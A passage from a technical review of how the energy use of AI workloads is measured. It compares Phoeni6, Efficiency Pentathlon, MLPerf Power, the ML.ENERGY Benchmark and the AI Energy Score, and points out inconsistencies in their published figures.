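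AbouElhamayed's group measured the energy use of both chips and found evidence of this energy lost to waiting. When they moved image preparation from the processor to the GPU, the GPU used less energy per image, even though it was doing more work. They attribute this to better use of the GPU.

Phoeni6's ranking of the formats is therefore plausible, but its percentages cover only the GPU's energy use, not the whole computer's. Measuring the processor as well, with RAPL or a wall meter, would give the full energy use. The BMP result also leaves out some of that format's disadvantages. A 500 × 375 photograph takes up about 563 kB as a BMP, while AbouElhamayed's JPG with the same dimensions took up 121 kB, so BMP needs more storage and moves more data. Phoeni6's measurements also exclude converting the files. Converting a JPG to a BMP means decoding it once, so it makes sense only if the network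 will read each file many times.

### Inconsistencies in the published results

The charts for the second experiment don't match the text for PNG. They show PNG using 44.59% of the total energy, JPG 30.98% and BMP 24.43%. From these shares, PNG used 44% more energy than JPG, but the text gives 10 to 15%. BMP used 21% less than JPG, which agrees with the text.

The text and charts are also inconsistent about the networks. According to the text, MobileNet was up to 6% more efficient than AlexNet on PNG files, but in the chart it used more energy, 52% of the two networks' combined total. Slides by Oliveira-Filho, Silva-de-Souza and colleagues (2026) for a July 2026 workshop, which are also titled *Phoeni6*, match the chart, describing MobileNet as better for JPG and BMP "but not PNG". The slides also list 23,000 photographs for this experiment instead of 50,000.

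The descriptions of the GPU in the first experiment are inconsistent. The paper's text describes two TITAN X cards with 32 GB of memory, a table lists "2x Geforce GTX TITAN z", and the slides describe a GTX TITAN Z with two 6 GB halves. These are different products, and a reader needs to know which one the group used to find out how its power sensor behaves. The database stores a unique identifier for the card, which the paper prints, but the description still contains a mistake. The second experiment used a GTX 1080 Ti, whose sensor measures power for only half of the running time.

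The equipment was also old by the time the paper appeared. The TITAN Z dates from 2014 and the 1080 Ti from 2017, and the first experiment used TensorFlow 1.12, from 2018. Newer hardware could change the format results in particular, because some data-centre GPUs, including the A100, have a dedicated circuit for decoding JPG files.

### A standard procedure and a validated instrument

Phoeni6 standardises the evaluation procedure but does not validate the measuring instrument, which requires comparing its readings with a trusted reference. The pipeline cannot correct a faulty sensor, and close agreement between automated runs may make the results look more reliable than they are.

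Oliveira-Filho's group compare Phoeni6 with five earlier studies and tools on nine features, including portability, automation and a central database. The nine features don't include agreement with an external meter, and neither experiment used one. The group also did not repeat an experiment on a second machine, so they have shown that Phoeni6 can automate a large study but not that another laboratory would get the same figures.

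The design does make validation easier. Since the collector is a separate program, a laboratory could replace nvidia-smi with a program that reads an external meter. The database also keeps the individual power readings and the identity of the card. If someone later finds that the card's readings are 4% too low, they can correct the stored results without running the networks again.

To use the pipeline, researchers have to build containers for new networks and collectors, identify the devices and learn how the database works. They can then run millions of measurements without supervision. The group's 2026 slides describe plans to extend Phoeni6 to computer clusters and to add other monitoring tools.

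### Two other designs

Phoeni6 lets researchers use their own machines. Peng, Cao and colleagues instead run every network on one server that they control (*Efficiency Pentathlon*, 2023). Laudi and Drechsler keep the workload the same and change the GPU (*Hardware Agnostic Energy Benchmarking For Machine Learning*, 2026).

| | Phoeni6 | Efficiency Pentathlon | Laudi and Drechsler |
|---|---|---|---|
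| Machine | The user's own | One shared server | Different GPUs |
| Workload | Networks in containers | Code from participants | Standard description of the calculation |
| Instrument | GPU power counter | External meter | GPU power counter |
| Boundary | GPU | Whole server | GPU or chip module |
| Idle power | Included | Subtracted | Subtracted |

**Efficiency Pentathlon** is a benchmark for language models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. Participants submit their code and weights, and a scheduler runs one job at a time. A meter on the server's power cables records the whole machine's power, with a rated error of ±1.2%. Measurement begins once the model and the data have loaded. The benchmark tests each model with fixed-size batches, random-size batches, one request at a time, and all the requests available at once.

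Peng's group tested models that translate German into English. The largest, with 4.7 billion weights, kept its GPU working at full power, but the GPU still accounted for only a third of the machine's power, so a GPU counter alone would have missed most of what the meter measured. The GPU's share was probably unusually low because the server has two 28-core processors and 1 TB of memory.

As in the training studies, a model's size predicted its energy use poorly. One translation model had more than four times as many weights as another, but it used about as much energy and translated better. Storing numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 cut the largest model's energy use by at least half but hardly changed the smallest model's.

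A shared server removes differences in hardware and sensors between participants, but the ranking applies only to that server. Del Rey's group found that changing the machine could reverse the ranking of two networks. Participants also choose their own software, so a score depends on the software as well as the model. Peng's group converted models to the ONNX format, which made them over 20% faster on single requests and reduced their energy use. They did not repeat the full measurements, because early tests had given consistent results.

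Their rule on loading suits text, which needs little preparation. In an image benchmark, excluding file loading and decoding would leave out the difference in energy use between PNG and BMP files.

The Bremen approach uses ONNX to make a workload portable. An ONNX file describes a network as a series of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Separate software translates these operations into instructions for a particular chip, so the same file can run on hardware from several manufacturers. Laudi and Drechsler have so far tested only NVIDIA's.

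The measurements covered an embedded GPU (the Jetson AGX Orin), a consumer GPU (the GTX 1080) and a data-centre GPU (the Tesla V100S). Each file contained between 1,000 and 5,000 matrix multiplications and generated its own random inputs, so little data had to move between the processor and the GPU. Each file ran once as a warm-up and was then measured five times. After idle power was subtracted, energy was plotted against the number of multiplications. The slope of the fitted line is the energy of one multiplication and excludes any fixed start-up energy.

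On the V100S, larger matrices took steadily more energy. On the Orin, matrices of 600 × 600 took less than matrices of 550 × 550, although they need more arithmetic. Energy use on the Orin also rose suddenly just above 512 and 640. Sizes divisible by eight used the least energy, and sizes not divisible by four used the most. Laudi and Drechsler trace the pattern to the Orin's tensor cores, circuits for matrix multiplication that work best with certain sizes. They conclude that a formula fitted to one GPU may be misleading for another.

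The tensor cores also affect the fairness of the comparison. All three GPUs ran the same file, but on the Orin the software automatically switched to a less precise number format that the two older GPUs do not support, so the Orin's arithmetic was slightly different. A fair comparison would need to use the same precision on all three, or at least report the precision used on each.

Laudi and Drechsler expect readings from different manufacturers' tools to be comparable because they are all in watts, but the tools may differ in accuracy and in which components they measure. The Orin combines a processor and a GPU on one chip, and its power readings come from a different tool, tegrastats, because nvidia-smi does not support it. Ranking the three GPUs by energy would require checking each sensor against a meter. The measured effect of matrix size on a single GPU is more reliable because it involves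 only one sensor.

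## MLPerf Power: an industry benchmark with metered hardware

Laudi and Drechsler could not rank their three GPUs by energy because nobody had checked the chips' sensors against a common reference. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, avoids this problem for most entries by requiring an approved external meter. It is an optional addition to MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware that began in 2018. Chip makers, server manufacturers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results to MLCommons, a consortium that reviews and publishes them.

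Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *MLPerf Power* and analyse 1,841 results from 60 systems. Many of these researchers work for companies that enter the benchmark, including NVIDIA, Intel, Google and Dell.

### How an entrant measures inference

Each test fixes the model, the data and a minimum accuracy. In one test, the machine runs BERT, a language model that can answer questions about a text, and must reach 99% of the original model's accuracy. A harder version of the test requires 99.9%. Without these targets, an entrant could save energy by running a less accurate version of the model.

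The measurement involves the machine under test, a power analyser between that machine and the wall socket, and a second computer called the director. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference v2.0* (2022) obliges entrants to use the consortium's own software, which works through these steps:

1. The two computers synchronise their clocks.
2. In a ranging run, the machine performs the test while the analyser finds the highest voltage and current.
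3. The software fixes the analyser's range to suit those peaks, and the machine repeats the test.
4. The director logs the power, while the program that feeds in the test data records when the test starts and ends.
5. The software averages the power readings that fall between those two times.

If the test takes less than 60 seconds, it runs in a loop until it reaches that length.

The ranging run matters because an analyser's error depends on its range. SPEC's *Power and Performance Methodology* (2025), from the benchmarking organisation that approves the analysers, gives the example of a device with an error of 0.25% of its range plus 0.4 W. On a 400 W range, the error is 1.4 W, which is 0.7% of a 200 W load but 1.4% of a 100 W load, above SPEC's 1% limit for alternating current. SPEC doesn't allow analysers to change range automatically during a test because they can lose readings when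 they do. It also requires at least one reading a second and a calibration within the past year.

The score is the amount of work per joule:

samples per second ÷ watts = samples per joule

A server that classifies 10,000 images a second while drawing 2,000 W scores 5 images per joule, or 0.2 J per image. Speed and power must come from the same run, so an entrant can't combine its fastest run with its lowest-power one. The power measurement covers the whole machine, including idle power, but the energy used to prepare the data doesn't count.

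Entrants submit all their logs, along with the analyser and power-management settings. Reviewers then check whether the measured power is plausible for that hardware and workload. The machine and the analyser must stay unchanged until publication, in case MLCommons wants an audit.

Under the 2022 rules, a result is invalid if nobody can replicate it. The rules also describe replication as difficult, because a reviewer would need an exact copy of the set-up, including the electricity supply, and two parts of the same model can still draw different power. They therefore advise entrants to offer their own machine for audit if a reviewer gets a different result. An audit can confirm that the entrant followed the procedure, but not that another machine of the same model would use the same energy.

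### From microcontrollers to training clusters

The systems in MLPerf range from sensors that draw microwatts on average to clusters that Tschand's group estimate at 10 MW or more. No single instrument covers that range, so the measurement method changes with the scale of the system.

| Scale | Instrument | What marks the start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Energy monitor for very low power | An electrical signal from the device |
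| Inference on small computers and servers | Approved external analyser | Times logged by the test program |
| Training clusters | Sensors in the servers or racks, with estimates for some network switches | Times in the training log |

**Microcontrollers.** A device that listens for a spoken command may be active less than 5% of the time. It uses so little power that the cable connecting it to a laptop could supply some of it without the meter registering it. MLPerf therefore places a small circuit board between the device and the laptop to isolate them electrically. The laptop instructs the device to run a set number of inferences, and the device changes the voltage on one of its pins when it starts and finishes. The energy measured between these two signals is divided by the number of inferences to give the energy per inference.

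The analyser measures the power of small computers and servers at the wall socket, but it is less accurate for devices with power adapters under 75 W, which draw current in short peaks. The total may also include consumption by parts that the test doesn't use, such as a Wi-Fi radio that the user can't switch off.

Fitting a meter to every server in a training cluster of 10,000 GPUs is impractical, and many clusters are in secure buildings. Entrants instead use the servers' own power sensors, or read the unit that distributes power to a rack if every server on it is working on the job. They must document the accuracy of these sensors. MLPerf's software calculates each server's energy by adding up its power from the start to the end of training, then adds the energy used by all the servers and the network.

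The figure for network switches is the least reliable part of this total. Many switches have no power reading, and cloud companies don't want to reveal their network layouts to competitors. MLPerf accepts estimates if the entrant explains them.

Estimated network power can be a large part of the result. Firmus' *Global leadership* describes a cloud company's entry in the Training v4.0 round, where entrants agreed to allocate the network's power in proportion to use. In the company's cluster, six servers share two switches, which connect to 16 more. In one test, Firmus reported an average of 5.079 kW per server, plus 2.013 kW for each server's share of the network. The network's share was 28% of the total, so a 20% error in it would change the total by almost 6%.

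### Four myths about power measurement

Tschand and colleagues explain several of their choices by listing four common misconceptions.

Measuring only the accelerator is not enough, because work shifts between components during training. The accelerators are busy while the neural network makes predictions and computes changes to its weights. The CPUs do more of the work when data is loading, and the switches do more when servers exchange results.

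A second misconception is that hardware ratings show how much power a machine uses. This applies to the thermal ratings of chips and to the ratings of power supplies, which manufacturers size with a margin for sudden peaks and for the failure of another supply. Tschand's group say that ratings often grossly overestimate consumption, but Fischer's test showed that an estimate based on a rating can also be too low.

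The third concerns PUE, which the benchmark leaves out because it describes the building. Suppose one server uses 1,000 Wh for a task in a building with a PUE of 1.1, and another uses 900 Wh in a building with a PUE of 1.4. With facility overhead, the totals are 1,100 and 1,260 Wh, so the less efficient server appears better. MLCommons also has no practical way to check the PUE each entrant claims. These are good reasons for a hardware benchmark to exclude overhead, but anyone who wants to know how much electricity a service uses still has to add it.

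Precise measurement is not always possible. Some data centres have meters only on the units that supply power to several servers, so the readings include machines that are idle or running someone else's job. Cloud operators also move jobs between servers, which makes measurement harder. For these practical reasons, MLPerf Power accepts less exact methods for training than for inference.

### What the results show about efficiency

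Of the 1,841 results, 590 come from data-centre inference, 792 from smaller computers at the "edge" of the network, 447 from microcontrollers and only 12 from training.

The paper reports an efficiency gain of up to 28% from software. This figure comes from one edge system that ran the same image classifier in four successive rounds and lost less than 1% of its speed. Processing 28% more images per joule reduces the energy used per image by 22%.

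Software has also produced larger gains than this one. Tschand's group compared pairs of data-centre entries from consecutive rounds that used the same processor and accelerators. Efficiency rose in 89% of these pairs, and in 18% it rose by more than half. Some changes may have come from differences in other hardware or settings, which the comparison did not match.

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the arithmetic and the data a chip has to move but can make the model less accurate. Entrants could use 8-bit integers for the 99% BERT test, but they needed a 16-bit format for the 99.9% test, where the machines were only about half as efficient. Newer chips added an 8-bit format accurate enough for the 99.9% test, and efficiency on that test rose to about 85% of efficiency on the 99% test.

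The increase from 50% to 85% is a factor of 1.7, which matches the paper's claim that quantisation can improve efficiency by up to 70%. This reduces the energy per answer by 41%. The gain depended on new hardware, so owners of older chips could not get it by changing the software alone.

With the software held constant, successive hardware versions of one accelerator improved energy efficiency on BERT fourfold. The paper's figures for this gain are inconsistent. It reports 1.72 times the speed at 0.38 times the power, which is a 4.5-fold gain, but its introduction puts the speed gain at about 1.5 times, which would make the efficiency gain 3.9-fold. MLCommons had not verified these particular results.

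Energy per task varies with the type of model, from 8.7 millijoules for classifying an image with ResNet to 111.4 J for an answer from Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights. Operation counts explain much of this range, but not all. The recommendation model DLRM-v2 performs only 6% more multiplications than ResNet but uses 2.3 times the energy, which Tschand's group attributes to moving data.

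Comparisons with microcontrollers need more caution. According to the paper, ResNet uses 321.7 times as much energy in a data centre as a smaller ResNet does on a microcontroller. At that ratio, the smaller model would use about 0.027 millijoules, but the paper gives 20 millijoules for the least demanding microcontroller model. Either one of the units is wrong or the two figures come from different hardware.

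The more than 100-fold improvements for the language models GPT-J and Llama 2, in about a year, also need careful interpretation. Both tests were new, and the first entries may have been poorly tuned. For GPT-J, MLPerf changed the unit of speed from answers to tokens after version 4.0. The group estimates 69 tokens per answer, so a chart that mixed the two units would show a 69-fold gain with no change in energy use.

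### Training on 64 times as many accelerators

Spreading training over more accelerators can finish it sooner. If the work divided perfectly, 64 times as many accelerators would take 1/64 of the time and use the same energy. Tschand and colleagues compared entries that fine-tuned Llama 2 on clusters of three sizes. From the smallest cluster to the largest, the number of accelerators rose 64-fold, training time fell by 93% and energy rose 3.8-fold.

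The three numbers are consistent with one another:

- The large cluster takes 7% of the time, so it is about 14 times as fast.
- It uses 64 × 0.07 ≈ 4.5 times as many accelerator-hours.
- Average power per accelerator, with the rest of the system included, is 3.8 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 85% of its level on the small cluster.

A job that took an hour and used 10 kWh on the small cluster would take about four minutes and use 38 kWh on the large one.

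Tschand's group give two reasons for the extra energy. The accelerators spend more time communicating, so each does less useful work per hour, and the larger cluster needs more switches. Energy rose by less than the 4.5-fold expected at constant power per accelerator, so that power must have fallen even though the extra switches added to it. The accelerators probably draw less power while they wait, but still enough to add substantially to the energy used.

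The size of this penalty depends on the job. The Llama 2 test uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and finishes quickly. A larger job can keep more accelerators busy. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that moving the DeepSeek-V3 test from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, with 97% of the ideal speed-up. At constant power per GPU, this would raise energy by about 3%. But that cluster grew fourfold, not 64-fold, and Koparkar gives no energy figures for it.

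### Cooling, phones and other gaps

The measurement boundary treats air and liquid cooling differently. An air-cooled server's fans count towards its score, but the pumps that cool a liquid-cooled server do not, because they are elsewhere in the building. Tschand's group say they cannot yet tell how much of a shared cooling system's power belongs to one job. SPEC explains that laboratory equipment can measure the coolant's flow and pressure but has no common way of sending the readings to benchmark software.

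This affects Firmus' claim that its servers performed about 30% better than air-cooled ones with the same type of GPU. Firmus immerses its servers in liquid, so the comparison leaves out the pumps but includes the competitors' fans. Its figures are also for direct current, so they exclude some of the conversion losses that a meter at the wall would record. SPEC advises against comparing direct-current and alternating-current results for this reason. The servers may well be more efficient, but part of the 30% could come from the measurement boundary.

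MLPerf Power does not include phones because their radios and sensors draw fluctuating power, they slow down when hot, and connecting a battery-powered phone to an external supply changes how it operates. MLCommons has tried low-power analysers for phones but has not settled on a standard method.

The choice of models is also limited. The paper's data-centre comparison covers nine, and the largest language model is Llama 2. Tschand's group say they could not test models with trillions of weights because these are proprietary and need too much computing power.

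MLPerf Power also leaves out light use, because it measures a machine only while it is running the test. SPEC reports that many customers' servers run at 5 to 20% of their capacity on average, and recommends measuring at several levels from full load down to idle. A lightly used server spreads its idle power over fewer answers, so each answer can take considerably more energy than in the benchmark.

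### Who submits power results

Companies choose which machines to enter and how to set them up, with some tuning for speed and others for low energy use. The rules limit this by requiring products on general sale to use the power management customers get, without manual adjustment during the test. Even so, the entrants are experts who may spend months on a few models. Their results show what a machine can achieve, and an ordinary user is likely to get less from it. The entries also change from round to round, which makes long-term trends hard to interpret.

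Taking part in MLPerf Power requires an approved power analyser. A basic single-channel model costs about $3,000, according to MLCommons' *Power Measurement*, compared with less than €10 for the wall meter in Fischer's test. The consortium's measurement code is public but depends on SPEC's licensed software, which the 2022 rules restricted to MLCommons members. SPEC's *PTDaemon Interface* warns that SPEC tested the approved analysers mainly on servers with one to four processors, and that they may lack the capacity or accuracy for machines that draw very high power.

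Participation in the power measurements has fallen sharply. The first round to include them, in April 2021, had 862 power results and 1,994 speed results, according to MLCommons (2021). In April 2023, nearly half of the entrants measured power, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains* (2023). The August 2024 round had 31 power results from three systems, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024).

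By September 2025, only two of 27 participants were submitting power results. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) lists them as Lenovo, for a data-centre system, and GATEOverflow, for an edge system. In the announcement, MLCommons asked for more power submissions. A power analyser costs little compared with a modern AI server, so its price probably doesn't explain the decline. The work of measuring and the risk of publishing an unflattering figure may matter more.

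For 2026, NVIDIA's announcements give no industry-wide count of metered entries. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* presents the company's Inference v6.1 results from September in terms of speed, as Koparkar does for Training v6.1 in November. A new benchmark that month, MLPerf Endpoints, does include a power figure. NVIDIA (2026) used it to compare two systems running Kimi K3, a large language model, at a similar response speed for each user:

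| System | Accelerators | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Power | Tokens per second per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 | 60 kW | 37 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 100.89 kW | 410 |

The newer system's result is 11 times as high, although MLCommons had yet to verify it. Koparkar describes the gain as throughput per watt, but the technical account specifies "provisioned power", which normally means the power set aside for a machine and can be more than the machine draws. If the figures are such allowances, the comparison is a static estimate, and the true ratio depends on how much of its allowance each system used. For example, if the GB300 system drew 70% of its allowance and the Vera Rubin system 90%, the true ratio would be about nine.

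## Measuring generative models: the ML.ENERGY Benchmark and the AI Energy Score

MLPerf Power compares machines running the same few models, but someone choosing a language model needs a comparison of many models on the same machine. Two public leaderboards provide this. The ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, from the University of Michigan, reports the GPU energy a busy server uses per answer. The AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, reports the GPU energy a model uses to handle 1,000 queries one at a time. A model can use several times as much energy per token when it handles queries one at a time, so figures from the two leaderboards are not interchangeable.

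### How a language model uses a GPU

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, and each token takes another pass through the network.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, recorded the power of an H100 in both phases. Power is high during prefill because the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. It does little per byte during decode, so much of the chip is idle until data arrives, and power stays well below the card's rating. Static estimates are therefore especially poor for language models. The worst estimate, for the small coding model CodeGemma 2B, was 4.1 times the measured energy.

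A server uses its GPU more efficiently by processing many people's requests together. The requests start and finish at different times, and when one finishes, a waiting request takes its place. The energy used for one answer therefore depends on what else the GPU is processing at the time, and no instrument can measure it separately.

Models also differ in the length of their answers. Given the same prompts, Mistral Large produced answers 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8x7B's. Energy per token does not reflect this difference, so Chung's group mainly reports energy per complete answer. Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, add that models divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence may be more tokens for one model than for another.

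Energy per token can fall while energy per request rises. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, a small Llama model on an H200 GPU handled 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. When the answers grew from 10 to 512 tokens, energy per request rose from about 74 to 371 J, but energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 J because the energy used to process the prompt was spread over more tokens.

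### From a busy server to one answer

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark runs language models on vLLM, an open-source program for serving many users at once. It works out the energy of an answer in four steps:

1. It submits all the test requests together, so that a queue forms.
2. It waits until the server is processing as many requests as its settings allow. The group calls this the steady state.
3. It records the GPU energy and the number of tokens generated for as long as the steady state lasts.
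4. It divides the energy by the tokens and multiplies the result by the average length of an answer.

As a formula:

energy per answer = (steady-state energy ÷ steady-state tokens) × average tokens per answer

Suppose a GPU uses 90,000 J in the steady state while it generates 300,000 tokens. That is 0.3 J per token, or 150 J for an average answer of 500 tokens. This figure covers prefill as well as decode, because the GPU processes new prompts as they enter the batch. It excludes the start and end of the run, when fewer requests share the GPU and each token takes more energy.

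Image and video generators are simpler to measure because all the requests in a batch start and finish together. The benchmark divides the batch's energy by the number of images or videos.

It then repeats the measurement with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. A larger batch usually saves energy but makes each user wait longer. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore sets a latency limit, and the software picks the lowest-energy setting within it. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Chung and colleagues set a limit of 100 ms per token, which is fast enough for most people to read along. The chosen setting took 77 ms per token and used 44% less energy than the fastest one. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, they set a limit of five seconds, and the chosen setting took 3.63 seconds and used 21% less.

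The group measures only the GPU's energy, because the same GPU model appears in many different servers and software can read its energy without access to the machine. They estimate that GPUs account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's provisioned power, so the omitted parts are substantial. The steady state is also more favourable than the conditions of a real service, which has quiet hours and spare machines. A provider's own production figures can include these.

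### A conversation and a reasoning problem

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, used this method on 46 models and seven tasks, varying the batch size and number of GPUs to test 1,858 configurations on the H100 and its successor, the B200. Version 3.0 of the leaderboard, which the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced in February, covers the same two GPUs. According to Michigan Engineering (2026), models can differ in energy use by a factor of 300 on some tasks.

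Two of the tasks show how answer length affects energy use. Models hold an ordinary conversation in one, and in the other they solve graduate-level science questions, writing out their reasoning first. On B200s, with each model at its most efficient setting, the models averaged 184 J for a conversational answer and 4,625 J for a reasoning problem, about 25 times as much.

Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, can do both. The group ran it on one B200:

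| | Conversation | Reasoning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at that batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Average length of an answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The last row follows from the two above it:

0.151 J × 627 ≈ 95 J, or 0.026 Wh

0.312 J × 7,035 ≈ 2,190 J, or 0.61 Wh

The reasoning answer takes 23 times the energy because it is 11 times as long and each of its tokens takes about twice as much energy.

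Tokens in a long answer take more energy because of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. As the answer grows, the GPU has to fetch more of this data for each new token. With 128 requests at once, a token took 0.209 J in conversation and 0.312 J in reasoning. The larger caches also filled the memory, so the server could not handle more than 128 reasoning requests at once. It could handle 512 conversation requests, which lowered the energy to 0.151 J per token.

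The two tasks use different questions, so the 23-fold difference does not isolate the effect of switching reasoning on. A difficult science question might well get a longer answer than a casual one with reasoning on or off.

The number of weights again predicted energy only loosely. A mixture-of-experts Qwen model with about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights active for each token used 3.56 times less energy per token than Qwen 3 32B. But a larger mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion weights active, used more energy per token than Qwen 3 32B because it needed more GPUs to hold its weights.

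Image and video generators usually start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the number of steps can affect energy use more than the size of the model. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion weights and 50 steps, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion weights and 28 steps. Generating one video used between 26 kJ and 1.16 MJ (7 to 322 Wh), depending on the model. These results are for default settings, and the model that used the most energy also produced one of the longer clips at high resolution.

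Preparing inputs on the CPU is a bottleneck for language models that accept images, as it was for Phoeni6's image classifiers. With a small Qwen model, the CPU could not prepare images and videos fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Across three Qwen models, energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times as high with images as with text alone, and 1.3 to 15 times as high with video. These figures exclude the CPU's energy use.

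### Why larger batches save energy

In the 2026 study, larger batches could cut energy per token three- to fivefold. A GPU draws part of its power, called static power, whether or not its circuits are doing useful work. It also has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every decode step, and much the same fetch that produces one token for a single request produces 64 tokens for a batch of 64. Tokens per second therefore rise much faster than power as the batch grows.

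For example, suppose a GPU draws 400 W with a small batch and generates 400 tokens a second, which is 1 J per token. With a larger batch, it draws 600 W and generates 2,400 tokens a second, which is 0.25 J per token. The larger batch increases power by half but reduces the energy per token to a quarter.

The saving shrinks once the GPU is fully busy. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder 30B approached this point at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, was still becoming more efficient on eight B200s when memory ran out. Pronk and Zhao tested small models on a desktop computer with two RTX 3090 cards, and energy per request stopped falling at about 100 simultaneous requests.

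Long prompts also limit the gain from batching. In the H200 tests with ten-token answers, increasing the batch size from one request to 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.31 when the prompt had 512 tokens, but only 1.17 when it had about 4,000. Processing a long prompt probably keeps the GPU fairly busy even for a single request, which leaves less waste for batching to remove.

### Settings that reverse a ranking

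**8-bit arithmetic.** The gains from 8-bit formats in MLPerf came from machines running at full load. Chung's group compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at different batch sizes:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Range for 8-bit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 13 to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
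| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no difference | 11% less |

The 8-bit version needs extra operations to convert and rescale numbers. A small batch can't fully use the GPU's faster 8-bit circuits, so the extra operations use more energy than the shorter format saves. With large batches the 8-bit version uses less energy overall, so a benchmark needs to test both small and large batches to show when 8-bit arithmetic helps.

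Qwen 3 Coder 480B was an exception: its 8-bit version used more energy at every batch size. The version of vLLM at the time had to divide that model's work differently between the GPUs, which left some of them idle until the slowest finished. The extra energy use was due more to this software limitation than to the 8-bit format itself.

**GPU generation.** The group compared the B200 with the H100 under the same latency limits. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. It also used less in 18 of 21 comparisons for images (median saving 15%) and 11 of 14 for video (median saving 4%). The video result is the weakest, since 4% is within the error that Yang's group found in a single card's power sensor.

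The H100 did best when users could not wait long. With a limit of 50 ms per token, two H100s running a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model beat one B200. The two older cards shared the work and could meet the limit with a batch of 128, while the B200 was limited to 64. With a looser limit, the B200 could use larger batches and usually did better.

The size of the H100s' advantage is unclear. The study reports that they used 53% less energy than the B200, but elsewhere it reports that the B200 used 53% *more* than the H100s in its worst result. The second figure would mean the H100s used only 35% less.

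**Number of GPUs.** At a fixed batch size, adding GPUs usually raises energy per token because the GPUs spend time communicating. But adding GPUs can lower energy per token if the extra memory allows larger batches. With GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, one H100 had room for only 64 requests. Two H100s had room for 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. One B200 already had enough memory for 3,072 requests, so a second only added overhead.

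### The AI Energy Score

The Michigan method suits engineers who run a service, while the AI Energy Score is for a wider audience that includes buyers, policymakers and ordinary users. The Score covers ten tasks, such as text generation, speech recognition and image classification. For each task, the designers assembled 1,000 queries from three existing datasets.

A model processes the 1,000 queries ten times on an NVIDIA H100 while CodeCarbon records the energy used. The score is the average GPU energy in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. It excludes CPU and memory energy, which is available separately. Text generators use 16-bit numbers, and models for other tasks use 32-bit numbers.

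Chung and colleagues object that the score fixes the batch size at 1, which its documentation confirms. The designers acknowledge that large services often use bigger batches to make better use of their hardware, but they chose one size for every model so that differences in batching could not affect the comparison. They give similar reasons for using one type of GPU and for leaving out the rest of the server.

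They also wanted the test to be easy to enter. Anyone can type a model's name into Hugging Face's site, and the test runs automatically. A company that keeps its weights secret can run the same software on its own H100 and upload the logs. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* describes proprietary models, which have millions of users a day, as a particular priority. Because the batch size is fixed, entrants don't have to do the tuning that MLPerf's expert teams do, but the results also don't show what tuning could achieve.

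The AI Energy Score gives each model one to five stars, a format its designers chose because it is simple and familiar. It divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use for a task into five equal bands, and models in the lowest band get five stars. The documentation also describes the top rating as going to the 20% of models that use the least energy, which is a different rule. The published ratings follow the equal bands, with nine of the 23 image classifiers (39%) receiving five stars.

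With equal bands, one very demanding model can raise the ratings of all the others. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard of December 2025, the models that find answers in a given text range from 0.06 to 178 Wh per 1,000 queries. The lowest band ends at about 36 Wh, so a model that uses 0.06 Wh and one that uses over 500 times as much, 34 Wh, both have five stars. The watt-hour figure is much more informative than the stars. But a device drawing 100 W uses 0.06 Wh in only about two seconds, which is short enough for errors in the sensor's timing to matter.

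A model's star rating also depends on when it was tested. The designers promise to recalculate every rating at each update, but the December leaderboard seems to use separate scales for text generators tested in February and in December. Google's Gemma 3 4B, tested in December, has four stars at 34.39 Wh, although it used more energy than Microsoft's Phi-4, which was tested in February and has one star at 28.74 Wh.

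Text generators are ranked in three classes according to the hardware they need. According to the documentation, the class for a 24 GB consumer card includes models with up to 20 billion weights. The documentation also specifies a precision of two bytes per weight, so those weights alone would take up 40 GB. The limits for the two smaller classes would be about right at one byte per weight.

The December 2025 update to the AI Energy Score added a test of reasoning. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that reasoning models used 100 times as much power on average as models without reasoning. Fortune (2025) published almost the same text a day later with a factor of 30, presumably a correction. Both articles refer to "power", but the score measures energy.

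Neither average describes individual models well. SmolLM3-3B used 18.35 Wh per 1,000 queries in the ordinary text test and 12,791 Wh in the reasoning test, almost 700 times as much. The ratio for Qwen3-0.6B was 46.

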